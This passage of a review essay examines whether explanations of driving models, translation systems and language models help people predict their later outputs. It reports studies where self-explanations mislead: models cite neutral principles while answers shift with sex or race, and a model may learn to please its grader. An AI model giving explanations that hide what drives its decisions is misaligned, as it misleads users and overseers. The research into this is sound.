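They had Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, label many examples of each link as consistent or inconsistent, and trained a smaller model on the labels to act as a critic. They then trained the driving model by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher scores more likely. The score combined the critic's verdicts with the accuracy of the path. For comparison, they trained other copies on American driving data with different scoring rules, and tested all of them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

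| Reward in training | All five links hold | Path fits stated manoeuvre | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.7% | 60.1% | 6.12 m |
| Accurate path | 43.4% | 73.6% | 4.17 m |
| Reasoning like an expert's | 57.5% | 78.3% | 4.28 m |
| Consistency, from the critic | 61.4% | 82.5% | 4.32 m |

The fourth link matters most to a passenger who wants to know what the car will do next. It improved by about nine percentage points compared with training for accuracy alone, but path error increased by 15 cm. Gemini both labelled the critic's training examples and marked the final test, so the model may partly have learned to produce what Gemini tends to mark as correct. Gemini's verdicts matched those of a majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link, which limits how large this effect could be.

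Foutter and colleagues then used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 German scenes. Their model's path responded properly to the hazard in 31.8% of the scenes, but its path and text both responded, with the right reason, in only 7.6%. The figure for Alpamayo-1.5 was 4.6%, or about three scenes against five, which is too small a difference to be strong evidence that either model is better. The low totals matter more, because a written reason would be most useful in rare scenes like these. In most of the scenes where the path of Foutter and colleagues' model responded properly, the text would not have given a passenger the right reason.

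Rewarding a model for agreement between its text and its path may also make it worse at answering questions. Chembu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5, which was built from a Cosmos-Reason model, scored 33.7 percentage points lower on their questions than Cosmos-Reason-2. They point out that its developers had rewarded it for matching its path to its text. OpenREAD, whose developers had rewarded it for correct answers regardless of its path, scored only 2.3 points lower than the model it came from. Chembu and colleagues suspect that rewarding agreement teaches a model to stick to explanations that fit ordinary driving. However, they compared only three reward schemes, in models that differ in many other ways.

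Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, went further and built agreement between the stated decision and the path into the model. Their model states one of four decisions about speed (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and a target, such as the speed to reach. A table converts the decision into a code for the planner. A simple rule can recover the decision from any path. For example, a path counts as "stop" if the final speed is below 0.5 m/s, and as "accelerate" if the speed rises by more than 1 m/s.

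Most training data pairs each scene with the one thing a good driver did there, so a planner can learn to copy the driver and ignore the stated decision. Zhang and colleagues therefore generated a path for every decision that would have been safe and legal in the scene. Since the images were the same for each path, the planner had to use the decision to tell which path was correct. In simulated driving, the stated decision disagreed with the planned path in 1.8% of frames. In MindDrive, the earlier model they built on, the two disagreed in 83.5% of frames, though over a larger set of routes. In a separate comparison of training methods, leaving out the alternative paths raised the new model's disagreement from 2.0% to 25.0%.

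Unlike AutoVLA's text, these decisions steer the car. When Zhang and colleagues forced a different decision on the model, the path matched it in at least 99% of frames. The model also drove slightly better than MindDrive, so such close agreement between decision and path need not make the driving worse. However, the agreement covers only speed, and matching a path to one of four words is much easier than matching it to free text about trucks and rubbish bins.

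### This manoeuvre and the next scene

Even when the plan matches the text, the car may do something else, because driving models replan several times a second and a later plan may replace the one the passenger has just read about. Zhang and colleagues compared one model's stated decisions with the car's actual motion over the following seconds and found that they disagreed in 52.4% of frames. For another model, SimLingo, the stated decision disagreed with the plan in 49.3% of frames but with the actual motion in only 21.0%. A developer who reduced only the disagreement with the plan could make the stated decisions a worse guide to the car's movements.

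These figures depend on where the boundaries between the four decisions lie. If a car announces "keep speed" and slows down two seconds later for a light that has just changed, that counts as a mismatch. The announcement was correct when it appeared, but it still failed to tell the passenger what the car would do next.

Better agreement between the text a car produces and the path it takes doesn't automatically help users predict what it will do in the next scene. Even if a car always did exactly what it announced, a passenger who read "slow down because of the pedestrian" would know only what it was about to do at this crossing. She would have to wait for a new announcement to know what it would do at the next one. That is fine for someone watching the screen, but it doesn't help a parent who must decide in the morning whether the car can be trusted on the road past the school.

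A passenger can predict the current manoeuvre if the stated action is right, even if the stated cause is wrong. For example, a car may announce that it will slow down for a vehicle ahead and then do so, although there is no such vehicle. But the passenger relies on the stated cause to predict what the car will do in the next scene. Yu and colleagues rejected a third of Alpamayo-1.5's texts, and 43 of those 50 contained a claim about the scene that the images didn't support. In one, the vehicle supposedly in front was in the next lane. A passenger who generalised from that text would expect the car to slow down at the wrong times.

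A little evidence suggests that the texts vary with the driving from one input to another. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs and found that its path shifted 5.3 times as far when the text changed as when it stayed the same. A passenger could reasonably take a change of text as a sign that the driving may change too, but would not learn from this how it will change. The link may also arise because stronger disturbances tend to alter both the text and the path.

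None of these driving studies gave people the car's reasons in some scenes and asked them to predict its behaviour in others, but researchers have run such tests on written explanations outside driving.

In this group of studies, *Commit2Drive* offers the most promising basis for predicting what the car will do next, which is a general rule rather than a single explanation. If the model detects a red light whose stop line is within reach, the rule forbids it to choose "keep speed" or "accelerate". Like an anchor, the rule has a condition that a passenger can check, and it applies to scenes that are new to the car. However, it holds only when the cameras pick up the light, and it restricts the model's stated decision rather than the car's actual motion, which contradicted that decision in about half of all frames.

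## Explaining one machine translation

Translation systems, like driving VLAs, produce their output in steps. They write one word at a time, and each word can affect the next. Researchers can estimate how much each word of the original and each word already written influenced the choice of the next word. The studies of these methods described here did not test whether users could then predict how the system would translate another sentence. Two studies with ordinary users instead tested how well people who know only one of the two languages cope with a translation they are given.

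### How one early choice changes the later words

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, whereas a translation system picks a whole series of words. (Strictly, it picks tokens, which may be parts of words.) With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are more than six billion billion possible four-word outputs. If x is the source sentence and y₁ to yₜ are the words of the translation, the system's probability for the whole translation is

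P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Every word after the first depends on the source and on the words already written, which researchers call the prefix.

Take the English sentence "This issue is old" and a system that translates it into Portuguese. "Issue" can become "questão", which is feminine, or "problema", which is masculine, and the words for "this" and "old" must agree with the noun. But the word for "this" comes first, so the system has to settle the gender before it writes the noun. The probabilities here are invented:

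| Step | If the first word is feminine | Probability | If the first word is masculine | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Esta | 0.52 | Este | 0.48 |
| 2 | questão | 0.90 | problema | 0.90 |
| 3 | é | 0.95 | é | 0.95 |
| 4 | antiga | 0.80 | antigo | 0.80 |

Multiplying the probabilities down each column gives 36% for "Esta questão é antiga" and 33% for "Este problema é antigo", with other wordings making up the rest. Both sentences are good translations, and a system that always takes the most probable next word will write the first. If a small change elsewhere in the text lowered the probability of "Esta" to 0.49 and raised that of "Este" to 0.51, three of the four words would change.

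Suppose a user asks why the system wrote "antiga". An explanation that covers only the English words can trace the meaning to "old", but it leaves out the reason for the feminine ending, which comes from "questão". The system chose "questão" because it had already written "Esta", which was only slightly ahead of "Este".

The range of acceptable outputs also makes forecasts hard to score. If a user predicts "Este problema é antigo" and the system writes the other version, the user has predicted the right meaning but missed three words. A forward simulation test for translation would need a rule for when two outputs count as the same.

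In *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) show that an explanation may reveal little about the choice between acceptable translations. They had a commercial system, a neural network and a native speaker of German translate "Students said they looked forward to his class", and got three different German sentences. Their method uses only inputs and outputs to link groups of source words to groups of translated words. It found mostly the same two groups in all three cases. Someone who saw only those groups could not have told which translator produced which German sentence.

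### How current systems are built

Most research on explaining translations has used encoder-decoder systems. The encoder turns the source sentence into a list of numbers for each token, and the decoder uses these numbers to write the translation. *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025) describes a shift towards decoder-only language models, which treat the instructions, the source and the prefix as one sequence.

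The shift to large language models is clear at WMT, an annual conference that runs translation contests. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 systems in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Most of the 36 that participants submitted used large language models, usually after extra training for translation. The best system was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model. Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs. In 2026, general-purpose models such as GPT 5.5 again ranked near the top in the automatic scoring of *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026). *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a system from the company Cohere, describes an older test set as mostly solved by the best systems.

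The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes how the team turned Gemma 3, a general language model, into a translator. The team first trained the model on example translations, some written by people and the rest by another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini wrote 128 candidates for each text it translated, and a scoring program selected the best. The team then used reinforcement learning, with rewards from several scoring programs, one of which penalised phrases that a native speaker would not use. Users prompt the model by describing it as a professional translator and asking for only the translation.

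This training makes a single translation harder to explain. A phrase may appear partly because a scoring program rewarded similar phrases during training, and scores for the source words cannot show that. Some systems also choose from several candidate translations. In the contest entry by Wu and colleagues, language models vote on the candidates, so explaining how the system wrote the winning one does not explain why it was chosen.

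### Attention read as word alignment

Many neural translation systems use attention weights, as the driving network of Kim and colleagues did. In translation, the weights apply to the encoder's outputs for the source words instead of the cells of a picture, and the decoder uses a new set for each word it writes. Drawn as a grid, the weights often look like an alignment between the two sentences, with the largest weight for each translated word on its counterpart in the source. A reader may take the grid as an explanation and conclude that the system wrote a word because of the source word with the largest weight.

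*Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2019) tested that reading on a German-English system. In one sentence, the system wrote "accessible" with most of the weight on "verfügbar" ("available" or "accessible"). The researchers then set that weight to zero and put the most weight on "alle" ("everyone"), but the system still wrote "accessible".

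They repeated this kind of test on about 139,000 words and punctuation marks, using several ways of changing the weights. They changed the weights for one word at a time and kept the prefix fixed, so that no change could spread to later words. The table gives the share of words that stayed the same. Function words include punctuation as well as words such as "the" and "of", and content words are the rest.

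| Change to the weights | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, with a new word in first place | 33% | 6% |
| All made equal | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| Unchanged under at least one of the above | 68% | 21% |
| Only the largest weight kept | 71% | 83% |
| All set to zero | 9% | 0% |

Moradi and colleagues concluded that attention alone cannot reliably explain the system's choices. For function words the evidence is strong. It is even stronger for the marker that ends a sentence, which survived at least one of the three contradictory changes 94% of the time, so attention is of little use for finding out why a translation stopped too soon. For content words, attention did better than the conclusion suggests. In 79% of cases none of the three changes left the word intact, and the single most heavily weighted source position was enough to preserve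 83% of them. (The true share of words that could survive some contradictory change is higher than 21%, since the researchers tried only three kinds.)

The test also assumes that one decision cannot have two contradictory justifications. This is debatable, because either of two causes may be enough to produce a word. In the "accessible" example, the encoder processes the sentence in both directions, so its output for "alle" probably contains information about the next word, "verfügbar". If so, the system could still have relied on "verfügbar" after the change. But this also makes it risky to read the grid as an alignment, because the weight on a word may also be a weight on its neighbours.

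Even a perfect alignment would reveal little about how the system will translate the next sentence. It would show that "verfügbar" became "accessible" here, which a bilingual dictionary already lists as a possible translation. The choice between "accessible" and "available" next time depends on the new sentence and on the words the system has already written. Moradi and colleagues did not test whether attention helps people predict that choice.

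### Dividing a choice between source and prefix

Attention over the source leaves out the prefix. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured both with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the score of the word that the system rates highest and passes that score back through the network, layer by layer. Each unit j splits its share R(j) among its inputs in proportion to how much each one raised its value. Leaving aside a constant term, input i receives

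R(i from j) = R(j) × z⁺ᵢⱼ / Σ z⁺ᵢⱼ

where z⁺ᵢⱼ is the contribution of i to j, counted as zero if it is negative. Suppose a unit has a share of 0.6 and its three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2. They receive 0.45, 0.15 and 0. Nothing gets lost on the way, so at every step t

Rₜ(source) + Rₜ(prefix) = 1

For the first word there is no prefix, and the source gets the whole share.

For "antiga" in the Portuguese example, the result might be 0.6 for the source, mostly from "old", and 0.4 for the prefix, mostly from "questão". A user would learn that both the source and the prefix mattered, which attention over the source could not show. But the user could not tell from these numbers that "old" supplied the meaning and "questão" the ending.

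Voita and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 English-French sentence pairs. The source's share fell as the translation went on, probably because a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words to use next and makes fluency matter more. They then replaced the prefix with the beginning of an unrelated French sentence. Even one wrong word made the source's share drop sharply at every later position. This is how a system can produce a fluent translation detached from its source, which researchers call a hallucination. Voita and colleagues link the problem to training in which the system only continues correct prefixes. A system trained on its own translations continued to rely on the source more than one trained only on correct prefixes.

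Voita and colleagues ignored negative contributions because the heatmaps that included them did not look reasonable. This choice deserves caution because it rests on a judgement of plausibility, and a different choice would have divided the same prediction differently among the inputs.

These findings support a rough prediction that a translation will probably continue badly if it starts with something unrelated to the source. But the prediction is based on averages over 1,000 sentences, which are close to a global explanation. A user who saw the shares for only one sentence could not have made it.

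### ALTI+ and detached translations

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, developed a method called ALTI+ that gives such shares for one translation at a time. Within each layer of the network, the output y is a sum of parts, with one part Tⱼ from each input j. The method gives the largest share to the part that lies closest to the whole:

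share of j = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − Tⱼ‖) / (the same quantity summed over all inputs)

Here ‖ ‖ means the sum of the absolute values. For example, suppose y is (3, 1), made up of (2.5, 0.5) from one word and (0.5, 0.5) from another. The size of y is 4. The first part is 1 away from y and the second is 3 away. Subtracting these distances from 4 leaves 3 and 1, or shares of 75% and 25%. ALTI+ then follows every route through the layers and adds up their contributions. If a source word supplies half of an intermediate result, and that result supplies 40% of the final one, that route contributes 20%.

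In one translation from Spanish, ALTI+ showed "for" depending on the earlier word "thanks", and "Williams" depending on "Mr.". To study detached translations, Ferrando and colleagues inserted a marker for an unknown word into the prefix of a German-English system. They selected cases where this turned a reasonable translation into one that shared almost no words with the correct version. The source's share was much lower in these cases than in normal translations.

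A low share could therefore serve as a warning that the system is no longer relying on the source. However, Ferrando and colleagues chose the detached translations before looking at the shares, and they don't report how often a low share would be a false alarm. Even without tampering, the source's share was also very low when a multilingual system translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa. They suspect that the system was behaving much as it does when it hallucinates, but say this needs more research. Since the share also tends to fall towards the end of a sentence, a useful warning level would have to depend on the language and the position of the word.

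ALTI+ also cannot explain why the system chose "questão" over "problema" in the Portuguese example. It can measure how much "issue" influenced the system's internal result, but it stops just before the last step, which turns that result into a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

Ferrando and colleagues tested part of their method against word alignments that people had marked in 508 sentence pairs. Its error rate was 38.8%, compared with 47.7% for raw attention weights. They acknowledge that an explanation can match human alignments without being faithful, or be faithful without matching them. Neither they nor Voita and colleagues tested whether the shares for one sentence help anyone predict the translation of another.

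### Rules for translating "this"

Anchors, the if-then rules that state where they apply, come closer to a forecast. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that an anchor can explain any yes-or-no fact about an output, such as whether the translation contains a particular word. They found anchors for the way an English-Portuguese system translated "this" in three sentences:

| English | Portuguese |
|---|---|
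| This is the question we must address | **Esta** é a questão que temos que enfrentar |
| This is the problem we must address | **Este** é o problema que temos que enfrentar |
| This is what we must address | É **isso** que temos de enfrentar |

According to the anchor for the first sentence, the translation will contain "Esta" if the English contains "This", "is" and "question". The system had learned a real rule of Portuguese. "This" becomes "esta" when it refers to a feminine noun, "este" when it refers to a masculine one, and "isso" when the sentence doesn't name the thing it refers to.

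A user can apply the first anchor to new sentences such as "This is a difficult question", where it will probably hold. But the search tests a rule only on altered copies of the original sentence, so the anchor can fail on sentences with a different structure. For example, "This man's question is simple" contains all three of the anchor's words, but a natural translation has "deste" ("of this") and no "esta".

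Each anchor also covers only one noun. To predict the translation of "This is the table", a reader has to know that the Portuguese word for "table" is feminine. For readers who know Portuguese, the three anchors are good evidence that the system handles gender properly. Other readers can't work out the gender from the anchors, and might even guess from "questão" and "problema" that nouns ending in -a are masculine, when most are feminine.

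The anchors also give no information about the rest of the sentence. The system translated "we must address" as "temos que enfrentar" twice and as "temos de enfrentar" once. Both are correct, and a user who had studied all three anchors would not know which to expect next.

The system that Ribeiro and colleagues explained predates 2018, and current systems are far better. But in 2025, Kocmi and colleagues reported that even the best systems still had trouble with gender in particular language pairs. Users should therefore be careful about applying a rule learned from one noun to the whole language.

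### English speakers judging Spanish translations

Many people use machine translation because they can't read one of the two languages. A list of source words that influenced "antiga" is useless to someone who doesn't know what "antiga" means. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) studied what would help such users. They asked English speakers who knew little or no Spanish to imagine passing official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 translations, participants decided whether it was safe to share or whether someone bilingual should check it. They then saw feedback on the same translation and decided again.

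The researchers recruited 73 people and analysed the answers of 72. Each person received one of four kinds of feedback:

- **Error highlights.** A program marked suspect words in the Spanish text and coloured them by severity.
- **Written explanations.** A language model, Llama 3, assessed the translation in fewer than three sentences of English.
- **Backtranslation.** Google Translate turned the Spanish back into English.
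- **Question-answer tables.** Llama 3 wrote questions about the English original and answered each one twice, once from the original and once from the backtranslation. Colours showed whether the two answers matched.

Five bilingual annotators had supplied the correct decisions. Ten of the translations were safe to share and ten were not. The last two columns below show the decisions made after feedback, separately for good and faulty translations.

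| Feedback | Correct before | Correct after | Good translations, after | Faulty translations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Written explanations | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question-answer tables | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Error highlights made no statistically significant difference, but the other three kinds of feedback all helped. People with question-answer tables ended with the highest accuracy, significantly above those with highlights or written explanations. Their lead over the backtranslation group was not significant. That group started with lower accuracy and gained slightly more (11.3 percentage points against 10.6). No group looked at the translations a second time without feedback, so a second look may account for part of each gain.

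The highlights failed because they marked words the participants couldn't read. One participant called them pointless because they didn't show what the marked words meant.

Written explanations did help people find errors. Each group made 360 decisions, and people given written explanations corrected 69 wrong ones, about the same as those given backtranslation or tables, with 68 each. But they also abandoned 48 right decisions, compared with 26 for backtranslation and 28 for tables. When Llama 3 misjudged a translation, readers had no way to notice, whereas people with two English texts could compare them. Participants nevertheless rated written explanations as helpful as the tables, at 4.39 out of 5. A newer model might do better, since *North Small Translate* reports that strong recent language models are now good judges of translations.

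Ki and colleagues took professional translations and planted errors in some of them, such as altered or missing details, so there was no translation system for this feedback to explain. The feedback came from programs that compared the Spanish with the English. The experiment therefore measured how well people can check a translation, and its participants could not have learned to predict a translation system.

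### Museum visitors and misleading translations

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, studied how people manage without feedback on translation quality. They tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. Each visitor read four short Spanish messages with English translations and chose which of two pictures each message described. Most could read little of the Spanish. The first and last translations were correct, and the middle two contained errors. In one message the writer had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation had "Write letters and signs". Visitors chose between a picture of letters on the floor and one of sticky notes on a wall.

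Such errors led people with little or no Spanish to choose the wrong picture more often, while people with good Spanish did as well as before. People with no Spanish also failed to notice errors visible in the English alone, such as "a bristle instrument" for a string instrument. This last result is less certain because only 63 people had no Spanish, and they were divided among three kinds of error.

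Xiao and colleagues concluded that these users relied on bad translations because they couldn't evaluate them, not because they were sure the translations were right. After each choice, visitors learned whether they had picked the correct picture. Visitors who had been misled by translation errors were slightly less willing to use the tool again than those who had seen only harmless errors (2.90 against 3.00 on a five-point scale), so people may learn a little caution from mistakes. The study didn't test whether they could predict which later messages the system would mistranslate.

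Xiao and colleagues point out that earlier research has mostly given users feedback on single translations and has paid less attention to what a system can and can't do in general. They suggest teaching this with simulated tasks like theirs. Such tasks would train users to predict a system's behavior, and a later experiment could measure the effect by asking people which sentences in a new list a real system will mistranslate.

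### Checking each output in place of forecasting

Checking may be all that users need for much everyday translation. The neighbour's guidance can wait while someone compares two English texts, because a bad translation does no harm until somebody acts on it. A passenger in a self-driving car has no such pause between the plan and the manoeuvre. Checking also avoids the sceptic's argument about local explanations, because the user checks every new output and so needs no information about other inputs.

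Checking a translation also still works after the system changes, while earlier predictions about the system may no longer hold. After Google's team trained Gemma 3 to translate, professional translators found fewer or less serious errors in most of the language pairs they tested. From Japanese to English, however, the new model was worse, mainly because it mistranslated names. A user who had learned from the old model to trust names would have missed these errors, but checking each name would have revealed them.

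How well checking works depends on how common errors are. Suppose a system makes 1,000 translations, 50 of them faulty, and users judge all 1,000 as accurately as the participants in Ki and colleagues' study did.

| | Good ones shared | Faulty ones shared | Faulty share of those shared | Sent to a bilingual reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 950 | 50 | 5.0% | 0 |
| Judge without feedback | 696 | 25 | 3.4% | 279 |
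| Judge with question-answer tables | 806 | 16 | 1.9% | 178 |

Using the tables removes about two thirds of the faulty translations but also sends 144 good ones for review. That is worthwhile for health advice if a bilingual reader is available, but a nuisance for a restaurant menu. The results could be worse in practice, because half of the translations in the experiment were faulty, and people who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

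This kind of check also misses some errors. If a woman writes "I am tired" and the system produces "Estoy cansado", the Spanish wrongly uses the masculine form. The backtranslation is "I am tired", which matches the original, so a table built from it would show matching answers. To catch the error, an English speaker would need a check of the Spanish itself that describes the problem in English, as a written explanation could.

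The evidence on backtranslation is also mixed. Ki and colleagues cite one study in which it made users more confident without making their decisions more accurate, and another in which it helped doctors find critical errors in medical translations.

Users must make other decisions before there is any output to check. A hospital choosing a system for discharge instructions has to estimate how well it will translate for next year's patients. In a live conversation, the listener hears the translation before the speaker can inspect it. These users rarely need to predict the exact words, but they do need to predict whether the translation will preserve the meaning, and for which kinds of sentence it won't. The hospital could get a useful error rate by checking a few hundred translations of typical instructions, without any explanation of why the system chose its words.

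A program can also forecast how well systems will translate a particular text, using the source text alone. Kocmi and colleagues used one to build a harder test for the 2025 contest, keeping the documents with the worst predicted results. A similar tool could warn a doctor to rephrase a sentence before translating it, but it would give only a difficulty score, so the doctor would have to guess which part to change.

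## Language models that explain their own answers

In the driving and translation studies, nobody read an explanation of one output and then predicted another. Researchers have run that test on language models, using self-explanations, which are a model's own written reasons for its answers. The results include the strongest evidence so far that an explanation of one output can help predict others. They are much clearer when another language model makes the predictions than when a person does.

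### Eagles, penguins and pork

Unlike a heatmap, a sentence can state a general rule. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. That answer would be false, but the explanation would still help the reader predict the model's answers if the model consistently applied the same false rule.

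Real explanations were less dependable. GPT-4 answered that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, was hard to get in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. But it answered "no" when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there.

To measure how often this happens, Chen and colleagues had language models write ten follow-up questions for each explanation. People then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. If C is the set of questions for which it did, then

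precision = share of questions in C that the model answers as the reader expects

generality = 1 − average similarity between two questions in C

One of their similarity measures divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring words such as "is" and "the". "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of their six distinct words. If C held only those two questions, generality would be 0.5. An explanation that also implied answers about Cairo or beef would score higher.

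On yes-or-no questions that need several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. General explanations were no more or less precise than narrow ones. The explanations implied an answer to only 59% of the follow-up questions, even though the question writers had tried to write questions that the explanations would answer.

Chen and colleagues had no comparison group without explanations, so a precision of 80% doesn't show that the explanations helped people predict the models' answers. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If the follow-up questions were equally hard, someone who knew the right answers could have predicted the models almost as well by ignoring the explanations and assuming the models were always right.

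People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (0.01 to 0.02), although the raters agreed with one another moderately well (about 0.38). This result doesn't depend on a comparison group, and it means that training a model to write explanations people like may do nothing to make its answers easier to predict.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of cases

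In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven datasets. Six were tables of records, such as those of employees who might quit or patients who might have heart disease. The seventh was a set of dilemmas for a self-driving car with failed brakes. They turned each case into a short description with a two-way choice and took 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each dataset.

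The model under test answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other language models then took the counterfactual simulation test, predicting its answer to the second case first without the explanation and then with it. Because a predictor that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

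For Gemma 3 4B, a small model, explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%. This rise of 10.8 percentage points is 36.5% of the possible 29.6, a figure called the normalised gain. A normalised gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative one would mean that the explanations made predictions less accurate.

Explanations helped on average for all 18 models. The smallest gain was 3.8 points, or 11%, for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B, and the largest was for Gemma 3 4B. Very small models gave the worst explanations of their own answers, but above a modest size there was no clear trend with size. Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model than Gemma 3 4B, had a normalised gain of 28%.

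One pair of cases shows how an explanation can help. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new, badly paid saleswoman in an entry-level job would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation put most weight on her short time at the company, and Sonnet's on her low pay and junior post given her age and education. In the second case, she had a postgraduate education and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' answers when they had each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

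### Where the gain came from

That example is unusually clear-cut. Across all the datasets, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations had average normalised gains of 30% to 36% across the five families, while the replacements had gains of 28% to 33%. The advantage of self-explanations, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, was consistent enough for Mayne and colleagues to conclude that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that outsiders lack.

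But around nine tenths of the gain remained after the swap, so most of what the predictors learned was evidently what any competent model would write to support the same answer. A reason that many models share is still useful for forecasting if the model being predicted acts on it. However, a high normalised gain is therefore weak evidence that a model has reported its own workings.

The predictors too often expected a small change in the case to change the model's answer, and correcting this produced some of the gain. The last two columns below show how often they predicted a change when the answer stayed the same.

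| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | False changes without | False changes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash predicted better without explanations than Qwen3-32B did with them. Its normalised gain was about 23%, compared with 34% for Qwen3-32B, so its smaller gain isn't only due to having less room to improve. The strongest models of late 2026 might gain even less.

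No explanation could have brought the gain to 100%, because a model may give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible gain by asking two models the same questions many times. It was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, but the models' explanations achieved only about 35%.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

In 15% of cases for Qwen 3 0.6B and about 6% to 9% for the larger models, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, though in some of these cases the predictors might have been wrong without an explanation too.

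In one driving dilemma, a car with failed brakes can go straight on into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to go straight on. Opus's explanation cited the principle of not actively causing harm, and GPT-5.2's cited the danger of swerving into people outside the car. A reader of either explanation would expect the same choice whoever was in the car. But when the researchers put the women in the car and had the men crossing, both models chose to swerve.

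The men die in both versions, so a reader could have predicted both choices from the rule "spare the women" but only one from the stated principles. A single pair of answers can't prove that either model follows such a rule, especially since the researchers recorded only one answer per case. But nothing in the explanations suggested that sex might matter.

An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in a management job earned over $50,000. Its explanation rested mainly on her occupation and mentioned neither her race nor her marital status, yet the model predicted that a black, divorced woman with the same job did not earn over $50,000. Across the income data, however, explanations misled all the predictors about equally often whether or not the two people differed in race, sex or age. The risk of being misled was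 higher when they differed in education or occupation. In the breast cancer data, it was 1.83 times as high when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy.

Results also varied greatly between datasets. The average normalised gain was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the driving dilemmas, where explanations made predictions worse for several models, including Gemma 3 12B (a gain of −30.4%). A user who had found a model's explanations helpful on medical questions would therefore have had no grounds for relying on them for moral questions.

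### Cases that differ in one or two features

The six tables have between 8 and 13 features each, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two of them. For the dilemmas, the researchers instead kept the same types of character and changed how many of each there were. Mayne and colleagues kept the cases close because predicting the answer in a distant case also requires knowing how the model would respond to facts that the explanation never mentions.

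They checked the effect of distance for Qwen3-32B by allowing inputs to differ in up to one, three or five features. The normalised gain fell steadily as the limit rose. They report that explanations still helped at the other distances, but the trend is what a sceptic would expect if an explanation holds near one input and weakens further away.

Users may meet few cases as close to the explained one as those in the main test. Suppose a table has 11 features, and any two people have a 60% chance of matching on each one, independently of the rest. About 12% of pairs would then differ in two features or fewer. Real features are correlated, so the true share could be higher or lower, but a loan officer who has read one explanation will mostly face applicants who differ from the one in the explanation in more than two features.

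### When people make the predictions

Mayne's predictors were all language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with 28 student volunteers as well as models. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

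Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain in accuracy could easily be chance in a study of this size, and practice could also have contributed, since the explanations always came in the second phase. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but their figures are better evidence that explanations make people feel able to predict it.

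The result also depended on how the researchers had made the follow-up questions:

| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
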